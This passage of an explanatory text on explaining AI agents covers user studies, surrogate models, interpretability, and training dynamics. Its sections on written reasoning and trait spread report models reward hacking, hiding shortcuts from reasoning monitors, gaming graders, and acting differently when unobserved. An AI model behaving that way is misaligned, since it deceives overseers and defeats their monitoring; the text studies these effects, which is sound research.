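Guessing would score 50%. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. In the 85% group, 17 people named the right pattern, but 9 of them predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. Baer and colleagues warn that this kind of pattern is hard to put into words, so asking people to state it may miss some who have understood it. Someone who understood little could also earn credit by briefly mentioning "peaks".

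In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) evaluated descriptive, generative and causal explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found that people's views of how useful each approach was depended on whether the goal was to predict an agent's behaviour or to understand it. A developer who picks an explanation because people find it useful for prediction may therefore pick the wrong one for an operator who has to understand the agent.

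Heinrich and colleagues also ran a computational evaluation without people and found problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations, meaning how well they matched the process behind the agent's behaviour. Someone who has learned an unfaithful explanation perfectly will give answers that fit the explanation and not the agent, so the test's answer key should come from running the agent.

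Towers and colleagues asked people what an agent was trying to achieve, rather than what it would do next. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of these agents' decisions and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

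| Explanation | Correct goal | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The sentence and the highlighted image covered only the next action, and people shown either one did about as well as if they had guessed. A sentence that tells people exactly what the agent will do next would let them score perfectly on a prediction test, so a developer who used only that test would never discover that those people didn't know the agent's goal.

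### Carrying an ethical principle to a new dilemma

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, tested whether people could pick up a robot's ethical principle from one explained judgement and apply it elsewhere. The robot first judged the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Depending on the group, the robot followed one of three principles:

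- Deontology: a plan is permissible if it contains no inherently bad action.
- Utilitarianism: a plan is permissible if it leads to the best outcome within reach.
- Do no harm: a plan is permissible if it doesn't cause anything bad.

Some participants read only the robot's verdict on pulling the lever and the reason for it, such as that saving five lives is better than saving one. Others read a contrastive version, which added the robot's verdict on leaving the lever alone and the reason for that verdict. Combining the three principles with the two versions gave six groups. The researchers recruited 300 people, dropped those who finished in under 3 minutes or took more than 30, and analysed the remaining 245, about 40 per group.

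Participants then read about a man on a bridge who can save the five only by pushing somebody into the trolley's path. They rated how likely the robot was to judge pushing, refraining, both, or neither to be ethical. They were told to set their own moral views aside.

People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than people who had read either of the other explanations. This held for both wordings. The strongest evidence comes from the deontological and utilitarian groups that read the shorter version. Both read the same verdict, that pulling the lever is permissible, but with different reasons. They made different predictions about the bridge, so they must have used the reasons. The do-no-harm result is weaker evidence. That robot had already objected to pulling the lever, so participants could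 have predicted its view of pushing by assuming that it always objects to killing one person to save five.

Contrastive wording helped little, although people's everyday explanations tend to be contrastive. No difference between the two wordings was statistically significant. In one of the two comparisons that came closest (p = 0.07), people in the deontological group were more inclined to expect the robot to approve of neither option if they had read the contrastive version. This shift was in the wrong direction, because the deontological robot permits any plan without an inherently bad action, and the contrastive version had said that doing nothing isn't inherently bad. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people who read the shorter, non-contrastive version may have worked out the contrast for themselves.

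Every group in the study got an explanation, so it can't show how much any explanation added to the verdict alone. It also compared average ratings between groups and didn't count how many people predicted the robot's judgement correctly.

Participants also had to guess that the robot's designer shared their view of pushing, because the deontological explanation contained nothing about pushing anybody. In the robot's model, the designer sets a number for how bad each action is, so a robot with the same principle but a neutral value for pushing would have permitted it. Participants guessed well, but a test like this can't distinguish understanding the robot from sharing its designer's values.

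### Asking people only for ratings

Contrastive explanations did somewhat better in a study that asked only for opinions. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied agents that choose actions based on their beliefs about the world, their desires (the goals they pursue) and their intentions (the plans they have committed to). In one example, an agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. The full answer to why it got its own card has six parts, including that it wanted kitchen coffee, that it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop, and that Ann, who has a coffee machine, was not in her office. The answer to why it got its own card *instead of a colleague's* has only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one.

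Winikoff generated 1,000 random agents and found that the larger the agent, the more a contrastive explanation shortens the full one. Once a full explanation had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became.

To find out whether people benefit from explanations, Winikoff surveyed 161 people and kept 104 after removing those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. All participants judged six scenarios, three with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone, but were not asked to make any predictions.

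People trusted both machines more after contrastive explanations than after full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Their sense of understanding was higher in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, because six independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time even if the type of explanation made no difference.

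Giving people an explanation was not clearly better than giving them none. In two scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff speculates that long or complicated explanations put people off. Some readers may instead have understood the reasons but disagreed with them. A few questions with right and wrong answers would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

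The study suggests that a contrastive explanation can leave out what the listener needs to know if the explainer guesses the wrong alternative. In one scenario, a robot explained why it flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it in the air, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation in this case, perhaps because throwing the pancake had never occurred to them.

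### Feeling sure and being right

Explanations can also make people more confident without improving their judgement. This undermines *trust calibration*, the match between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of it, and could change their answer after each.

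| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved accuracy, with little change in confidence. When people saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same and their confidence rose by a small but statistically significant amount, though the group was small.

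The same researchers found a case where explanations helped a lot. Eighty people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5%. Perhaps people can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than an account of a visual pattern.

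Results from other experiments differ on how common the problem is. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested AI advice in several rhetorical styles, and people's confidence rose with every style, including those that did not improve their accuracy. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident with either of two kinds of explanation or with none (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise reports no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well confidence tracked accuracy. So researchers should test for inflated confidence rather than assume that every explanation causes it.

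An experiment with 200 people may help to explain the disagreement. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify prices with an AI's help. The transparency that explanations provided directly made people less likely to abandon a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. But it also made them trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both of these made them more likely to make that mistake. The balance between these effects could easily differ between tasks.

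In those studies, people judged prices, puzzles or claims with advice from an AI. People also misjudge how well they understand when the question is about the agent itself. When Towers and colleagues gave people the sentence describing Ms. Pac-Man's next action, the answers they marked "very confident" were right 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. People felt they understood almost as well with the sentence as with the video, but the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers.

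Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't show whether it is. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted a system more also tended to believe that their trust matched its performance. Rehman notes that they may have been confident in their trust even where it was excessive.

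### Different people need different explanations

Explaining the rescue agent to a swimmer by showing its numbers may well backfire, even though there are so few of them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which people saw an agent's *Q*-values, its estimates of what each action is worth, without any context. People with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in them. Those with a background associated numbers with logical reasoning, while those without one saw the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

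More detail can also make a system harder to supervise. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, using models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they had and whether their workings were visible. Participants were better at predicting the output of a model with few inputs and visible workings. But they were worse at spotting a model's large mistakes when they could see its workings, apparently because there was too much information to take in. An operator might therefore correctly answer every question about how the rescue agent works and still miss a fault.

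Giving people more control over explanations doesn't reliably help them understand. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study of 64 non-experts, some of whom could adjust the settings that generated explanations of a classifier. They did no better on objective tests of understanding than people with fixed settings, and they found the work more demanding and frustrating. The group with fixed settings felt that they understood the classifier best.

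People's prior knowledge also matters. In Rehman's survey, the link between seeing a system as explainable and feeling that one understood it was more than three times as strong among people who knew a lot about AI as among those who knew little. A developer who tests explanations on colleagues will therefore probably overestimate how well they work for everyone else. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the whole field has this problem, because its methods have largely helped developers find faults but have served end users, deployers and auditors poorly. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard package of evidence for auditors about what an agent did, called a Minimal Explanation Packet.

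### A test for the rescue agent

Suppose the rescue agent has a lay user who may one day need rescuing, an operator who sets its parameters and monitors it, and an auditor who investigates complaints. A test of whether these people understand the agent needs a separate explanation and separate questions for each role.

The explanation for lay users has four sentences and no equations. The agent helps about seven times in eight. It weighs its own loss against the other person's gain, which it counts at half value. When it ignores somebody in ordinary trouble, it does so by chance, not because of who they are. It learns from experience, so it needs time to adjust when conditions change.

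The operator also gets the two equations, the payoffs, the parameter values and a warning that the agent learns only when it helps. The auditor gets all of this plus the log with its random draws, the version history and a record of where the parameters came from. The lay user answers from memory, because someone in the water won't have the page with them. The operator and auditor may keep their documents and use a calculator.

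| Role | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lay user | Of 100 people in ordinary trouble, how many will it help? | About 88; accept 80 to 95 |
| Lay user | A rescue costs the agent as much as the person gains. Once it is used to such cases, will it usually help? | No, because it counts the gain at half value |
| Lay user | It helped one person and ignored another in the same trouble. What was it about the second person? | Nothing; it was chance |
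| Operator | The cost rises to 1.2 and the benefit falls to 2. How often will it help once it has settled? | 31% of the time |
| Operator | You lower *w* from 0.5 to 0.2. How likely is it to help the next person? | Still 88% |
| Operator | After how many more rescues will it help less than half the time? | Eight |
| Auditor | *Q* was 0.5 and the draw was 0.90. What did the agent do, and would *w* = 0.55 have changed that? | It ignored the person; yes if it had already relearned, otherwise no |
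| Auditor | *Q* was 0.05 before a rescue and 0.14 after it. Does this fit the disclosed model? | No; the learning rate must be 0.2, not 0.1 |
| Auditor | Can you confirm *w* = 0.5 by counting rescues at the usual payoffs? | No; other values fit equally well |

The operator's third question shows that an explanation has to convey how gradually *Q* changes. After the change, each rescue moves *Q* a tenth of the way from its current value towards the new reward of −0.4. *Q* falls to 0.03 after seven rescues and to −0.01 after the eighth, which takes the chance of helping just below one half. Someone who thinks of *w* as a switch will get both the second and third questions wrong.

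To find out what the explanation contributed, the tester needs comparison groups for each role. All groups first watch the same few encounters. One group then reads the explanation, another reads nothing, and a third reads a placebo text of the same length, such as praise for the agent's advanced learning process. If the third group does as well as the first, the questions are too easy or the explanation is uninformative.

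Each participant also states how likely they think each of their answers is to be right. Suppose the explanation raises average confidence from 60% to 80% but correct answers only from 55% to 58%. People would then be much more confident in their understanding of the agent, although it had barely improved. The explanation should not be released in that form, however much they liked it.

The tester should set the pass mark in advance and report how many people reached it, since an average can hide wide differences between people. Among Baer and colleagues' participants with fully correct heatmaps, some predicted very well and others were near chance, so few scored close to the average of 69%. That study planned for 50 people per group, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. A tester could recruit 150 lay users fairly easily but would struggle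 to find 150 auditors, and may have to watch a few auditors think aloud as they work through the log.

If many operators expect a lower *w* to take effect at once, the developer should rewrite the sentence about relearning and test it on new people, because anyone who has already seen the answers can pass from memory.

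## Agents too large to explain by citing their parameters

Anyone with a calculator can work out what the rescue agent will do, because its model has two equations and a handful of numbers. Many other agents choose using neural networks with billions of parameters. Such an agent also has an equation and parameter values, and it can be as transparent as the rescue agent if its developer publishes the weights and keeps a full log. But changing one parameter at a time, which explained the stranger's rescue, explains almost nothing in a large network.

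### Why the weights do not explain a choice

A network's equation is short. Each layer takes a list of numbers *h* and computes

next h = f(Wh + c)

where *W* is a table of weights, *c* is a list of constants and *f* is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. The last layer gives each action a score, and a softmax rule can turn the scores into probabilities, as in the rescue agent.

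A computer can even run a version of the change test by calculating, in a single pass, how much a small change in each weight would alter the scores. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. The result is a list of a billion small numbers. Suppose a robot lifeguard's score for swimming out exceeds its score for staying put by 2, which gives it an 88% chance of swimming out, and that raising any one weight by 1 would narrow this gap by 0.01. To close the gap with a single weight, a tester would have to raise it by 200, far beyond any value it would normally have. Raising all billion weights by 0.0000002 would also close it. If no weight may move by more than 0.001, the tester can close the gap by raising any 200,000 of them by that amount.

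Halpern and Pearl's definition allows a cause to be a set of facts, so each of those sets of 200,000 weights equally qualifies as the cause. There are far too many sets to list, and no reason to cite one over another. In a real network, some weights matter more than others and their effects don't simply add up. The difficulty is the same, though, because almost no single weight makes a difference to the behaviour that the weights jointly produce.

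The rescue agent has few parameters, and each has its own meaning. For example, *w* appears in one place in one equation and has the same role at every encounter, so "it counts other people's gains at half value" is a complete description of *w* = 0.5. A weight in a network, however, specifies only how strongly one unit affects another, and its effect on the agent's choice depends on the input and all the other weights. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer along with all their connections, thousands of entries in the table change places, but the agent behaves exactly as before.

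When an agent has too many parameters for citing them to explain its behaviour, explainers look for a shorter description in terms that people understand. They may fit a simpler model to the agent, attribute goals to it, search the network for meaningful parts, or read what the agent writes about its reasons. Any of these descriptions can be easy to follow and still misrepresent the process that produced the behaviour.

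### Surrogate models

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one and used to explain it. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, built one for two robot boats that surveyed part of the Charles River in Boston. Ten simulated missions gave them 5,056 records of what a boat was doing and of five facts about its situation, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. They trained a decision tree with at most 15 endpoints to predict from those facts which of six behaviours the boat was carrying out. A program turned the tree's predictions into sentences for the operator.

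The surrogate tree identified the right behaviour about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time in a trial with real boats. This probably doesn't mean that the tree had improved, because the boats in the trial never had to hold their position, which was one of the behaviours it had confused with others in simulation.

Even so, one of the paper's four illustrated explanations was false. The boat had already started its survey, but the surrogate got this wrong because of the value of one input. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that most of its errors have the same source, a variable inside the boat's control program that the surrogate had no access to. A surrogate for the rescue agent without access to *Q* would have the same problem. Its data would show the agent helping more often over time, with no change in the people or the payoffs to explain the increase.

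The explanation also depended on how the researchers extracted it from the surrogate. They could list the inputs the tree had used, or calculate Shapley values, which divide the difference between a model's typical output and its output in a particular case among the inputs. In the false case, the tree had used three inputs, but the Shapley values attributed the difference to the current objective alone. Both explanations may be defensible, since a tree can test an input that hardly affects the result. But both describe the surrogate rather than the boat, and the operator hears only one of them.

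A surrogate can also predict an agent's choices perfectly but cite the wrong cause. Suppose that in all the rescue agent's records, people near the shore gained 3 from being rescued and people further out gained 1. A tree that tested only distance would predict the agent's choices as well as one that tested benefit, but it would generate the explanation "it ignored him because he was far out", even though the agent's model contains no distances. The mistake would show up only when somebody near the shore stood to gain 1, so a developer should test a surrogate on cases that break the usual correlations as well as on typical ones.

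### Graphs that attribute intentions

People often explain each other's behaviour by citing goals. Someone who sees a lifeguard run towards the water says that she is going to save a swimmer. *Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make such claims about a machine and attach numbers to them, using only observations of its behaviour.

The observer first divides the agent's situations into categories that the listener understands, such as "near the delivery area" (within two spaces of it). The observer then counts how often the agent takes each action in each category and where each action leads. These counts form the *policy graph*. Next, a person proposes something the agent may want. The observer uses the graph to calculate how likely the agent is to achieve it from each category. In categories where this probability passes a chosen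 threshold, the observer attributes the intention to the agent.

Suppose observers watch the robot lifeguard respond to 100 calls for help. It goes to the water's edge 60 times, enters the water 50 times and reaches the swimmer 48 times. If the proposed desire is to reach the swimmer, the probability of fulfilling it is 0.48 when the call comes, 0.80 at the water's edge and 0.96 in the water. The three categories occur 100, 60 and 50 times, or 210 times in all.

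| Threshold | Where the robot counts as intending a rescue | Share of occasions explained | Share of those intentions fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | In the water | 24% | 96% |
| 0.7 | In the water and at the edge | 52% | 87% |
| 0.4 | Everywhere | 100% | 69% |

At the high threshold, the observer is nearly always right but can't explain why the robot walked to the water's edge. Lowering the threshold lets the observer explain everything, including the 40 occasions when the robot heard a call and stayed where it was, but makes the explanations less reliable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this a trade-off between interpretability and reliability. Their method shows users both figures so they can choose a threshold that suits their purpose. They applied it to agents in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked and to records of people driving.

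The method doesn't require access to the agent's internals, so outsiders can use it even when a developer discloses nothing. Its weakness, as the paper acknowledges, is that a person has to guess the agent's desires. If swimmers in trouble usually wore orange life jackets, a robot that swims towards anything orange would produce the same graph as one that saves people. A high score shows that the agent reliably reaches the proposed goal, but not that anything in the agent represents that goal.

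In the graph, what happens next also depends only on the current category and action, so the graph can't represent learning. If half of the observations came from a rescue agent with *Q* at 0 and half from one with *Q* at 0.5, the graph would give a 69% chance of helping, which is wrong for both. Replacing the counts with a neural network that tracked the agent's history might fix this, but that second network would also need to be explained.

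### Features and circuits inside the network

With open weights, researchers can look inside the network for the cause of an agent's behaviour instead of guessing it from the behaviour alone. Each layer of a running network produces a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers look for a *feature*, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something meaningful, such as the presence of a swimmer. They often represent a feature as a direction *v*, a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, and measure how strongly the feature is present by multiplying *v* and the activations entry by entry and adding up the results.

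To find out whether the feature matters to a choice, researchers remove it and run the rest of the network. Suppose there are only two activations, *h* = (2, 1), and the feature's direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The reading is then 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*v* from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which gives a reading of 0. If the robot lifeguard then stays on the beach, the feature has passed the same kind of test as *w* did in the rescue agent. Researchers can test a circuit similarly, by disabling it or running it alone.

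A reading that rises and falls with an agent's behaviour is not enough to show what caused that behaviour. The web page *Reward Hacking* summarises an example from Anthropic's report on its language model Claude Mythos Preview. Testers asked the model to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The reading for a direction labelled "desperate" rose steadily through the failed attempts, then dropped sharply when the model settled for a trivial shortcut, setting the free variables to zero. Something like desperation may have driven the model to cheat, or repeated failure may have raised the reading and led to the shortcut separately. To tell which, someone would have to hold the reading down during the failed attempts and see whether the model still took the shortcut.

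Removal also has problems. If two parts of a network can each do the same job, disabling either one changes nothing, and a tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing a direction may also push the activations outside their normal range, so that the agent stays on the beach only because the network no longer works properly. And as the tiny XOR network showed, many different circuits can pass the same tests.

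How far this approach can go depends partly on whether networks have meaningful parts. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks. The essay argues against the view, held by many researchers, that a neuron typically helps represent several unrelated things. In Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, some 90% of neurons seemed to have one main job and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, large networks have something closer to *w* than their weights suggest, namely units with a meaning of their own. There would still be far too many units to list, so an explainer would have to find the few that made the difference to a given choice.

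### The agent's own written reasoning

Agents built on language models usually write out their reasoning before they act, but nothing in how these models work guarantees that the text mentions what made the difference to the choice. The text looks like the ideal explanation because it is in plain language and is about that specific choice. It can also be part of the cause, because the model reads its own text as it goes on.

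Google came across a clear example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that this was a small run and not part of any production model. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

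On these figures, roughly 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start were silent, and the model mentioned the other 89. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, those 100 had become 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts had quadrupled, while mentioned ones had fallen by only a tenth. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have seen a fall of 61% and concluded that the problem was shrinking, although the total number of shortcuts had risen by about a quarter.

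Google could also compare this run with a similar one in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's thoughts. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But leaving the reasoning alone doesn't make it complete, since about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned at the start.

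Other training pressures can make a model's written reasoning diverge from its actions, even when they don't target the reasoning directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models that learned to take shortcuts during reinforcement learning. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing from how it wrote before this training. Those models still learned to take shortcuts, but their written reasoning was about actually solving the problem. Perhaps imitating the old style of reasoning was the easiest way to keep the penalty low.

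An agent may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and its written reasoning can then explain less of what it does. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes a technique called recurrent depth that lets OpenAI's Astra model operate outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models.

The text is still useful. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An investigator has a strong lead when an agent writes that it is about to exploit a faulty test and then does so, but learns much less when the agent writes nothing of the kind.

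Investigators can also change what the agent believes and watch what it does, without relying on its own account of its behaviour. The forum post *why do models task game* uses this method to study shortcuts taken by several language models. It found that whether one of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, took the shortcut depended causally on its beliefs about whether anyone was overseeing it, how capable the grader was, and whether it would get points for partial success. This is the same kind of explanation as the one for the rescue agent, but it cites beliefs instead of *w* and the payoffs, and it doesn't cite the model's weights. It explains how often the model takes shortcuts under different conditions. To explain what the model did on a particular occasion, an investigator must also find out what it believed then.

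### Explaining which traits spread in training

The rescue agent's update rule determined where its behaviour settled. Nobody can derive by hand where a billion weights will settle, but researchers have started to find short equations for a coarser quantity, the share of a model's attempts that show a given behaviour.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains one for a language model that goes through two stages of training. The model first learns from example answers and then from rewards. In the second stage it makes a group of attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The *advantage* of an attempt is how far above average it scores, in standard deviations. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and has a mean advantage *A*, its log-weight (the logarithm of a number proportional to its probability) grows in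 each batch by

κη × π × A

where κη is a constant of the training method. The rule resembles equations from population genetics, in which a gene spreads according to how common it is and how much it helps.

Suppose the attempts divide into those with the behaviour and those without, and the first kind scores *g* standard deviations higher. Advantages average out to zero within a group, so the behaviour has an advantage of (1 − π)*g* and its absence has −π*g*. Applying the rule to both and subtracting, the logarithm of the behaviour's odds grows in each batch by

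2κη × g × π(1 − π)

A rare behaviour therefore spreads very slowly at first, however high its reward. If two behaviours have the same *g* and do not compete, but one starts at 20% of attempts and the other at 1%, the second will have reached only about 1.07% when the first reaches 50%. The second needs 17 times as many batches as the first to reach 50%. Since training stops after a limited number of batches, the starting share can determine which behaviours users see.

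*Beam Model Technical Report* compares predictions from the start of the second stage with the results of 318 training runs. The starting share was informative by itself, but some behaviours became much more or less common during training, and predictions that used both the share and the advantage were more accurate. This is an explanation because there are few parameters (π, *g* and κη) and each has a meaning, as the rescue agent's parameters do. However, they are parameters of the training process rather than of the agent.

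Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, pursues the same aim more generally by examining which pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes these pressures quantitatively, so researchers can measure and compare what they have mostly argued about in words. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

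A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either by a trick that works only on that kind or by working out what the grader rewards, which works on every kind. Each batch in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.1, and the general strategy starts with a millionth of the weight of each trick. After 200 batches on one kind of task, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick still has a million times the weight of the general strategy. If the 200 batches are split evenly across ten kinds of task, each trick is reinforced in only 20 batches and the general strategy in all 200, so the general strategy ends up with about 28 times the weight of any trick. With four kinds of task, it ends up with about 1.6 times the weight.

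*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is initially, the more varied training must be before it becomes dominant, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. These toy models assume that a general strategy exists for training to find and that it earns as much reward as the tricks do. Both assumptions may fail for real models on a given set of tasks.

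*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Regret is the reward that an agent misses compared with the best possible policy. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps, and a measure of the policy's complexity rose at the same moments. So an agent may do something crude halfway through training because a better policy is too complex to have emerged yet.

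These equations predict that reward-seeking could spread, but it is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users want. When they do, a model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to help its user, much as two rescue agents with different weights made the same choices until the benefit changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

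The training between the early and late versions explains why the late one favours its grader more. This is a contrastive explanation of a tendency, and it doesn't necessarily explain any particular answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the early version sides with the grader in 40% of cases and the late version in 70%. Of every 70 answers in which the late version sides with the grader, at least 30 would have gone the other way without the extra training, but the other 40 might have come out the same. An investigator can't tell from these figures which group a suspicious answer belongs to, and can say only that there is at least a 43% chance that the extra training made the difference.

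To go further, the investigator needs evidence about that occasion, such as what the agent believed or which features were active. For the rescue agent, the random draw in the log was such evidence.

### Whether to require simple models

Since every substitute can fail, some researchers want high-stakes decisions left to models that people can understand directly. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. People affected by a decision then can't know whether the explanation is wrong in their case. Rudin also disputes that simple models are less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a rule with three conditions, based on age, sex and past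 offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

The robot boats provide some support for this. With five facts as input, a readable decision tree predicted the boats' behaviour about as well as a neural network did. When a decision depends on a few recorded facts with clear meanings, a developer who uses a large network may be giving up explanations without gaining any accuracy.

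The case for requiring readable rules is weaker for agents that have to see or use language. Nobody has written a short equation that recognises a drowning person in a camera image. Suppose a network recognises 95% of people in trouble and the best readable rule recognises 80%. Among 1,000 people in trouble, requiring the readable rule would mean missing 150 more. It would be hard to justify this to their families by saying that the robot's mistakes were easy to explain.

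A defender of simple models could reply that the 95% comes from tests and may not hold on another beach. If the network misses 50 people and nobody knows why, nobody can tell whether it will keep missing everyone in a dark swimsuit. That is a problem, but it is at least as good a reason to test the network on more beaches and swimsuits as it is to ban it. Simplicity doesn't guarantee good supervision either. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching its large mistakes.

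Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by dividing the agent in two. A network estimates a few quantities from the camera image, such as the chance that someone is in trouble and how dangerous the water is, and a small model like the rescue agent uses them to decide what to do. An explainer can then derive the decision exactly from those quantities. If the robot ignored a swimmer because the network put the chance of trouble at 3%, the explainer still has to find out why, but knows that the fault was in the network's estimate, not in how the small model weighed the swimmer's life against the robot's. The drawback is that the small model can use only the quantities its designers thought of. A network that made the whole decision might have responded to something they left out, such as a second swimmer already on the way.

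This division suits a robot with a few actions better than an agent that writes software or negotiates by email, whose possible actions are as varied as language. Requiring simple models would in effect ban such agents. A ban may be right for some uses, such as deciding on parole, where a person is entitled to the actual reasons and a short rule performs about as well as a large model. For other uses, it seems fairer to require developers to build the best simple model they can, measure how much worse it performs, and publish the difference before they deploy the large one.

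## Showing that a choice is right

Explaining why the rescue agent helps does not show that it *should* count other people's gains at half the value of its own. Its weight on other people's welfare, *w* = 0.5, together with the payoffs and *b*, gives a complete causal explanation of why it usually helps. But the same equation explains an agent with *w* = 0 equally well. That agent's estimate of the value of helping settles at −1, so it leaves about 98% of people in the water, and the derivation does not show that this is worse.

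### Reasons that explain, motivate and favour

"The reason she did it" can mean several things. Suppose a woman swims out to save a drowning man because she believes he is a famous actor and hopes to get her picture in the papers. He is really a plumber who looks like the actor. The resemblance explains why she swam out, since she wouldn't have done so without it. But she never thought about the resemblance. She acted on the false belief that he was the actor. The fact that he would otherwise die counted in favour of swimming out, but that alone would not have moved her to do it.

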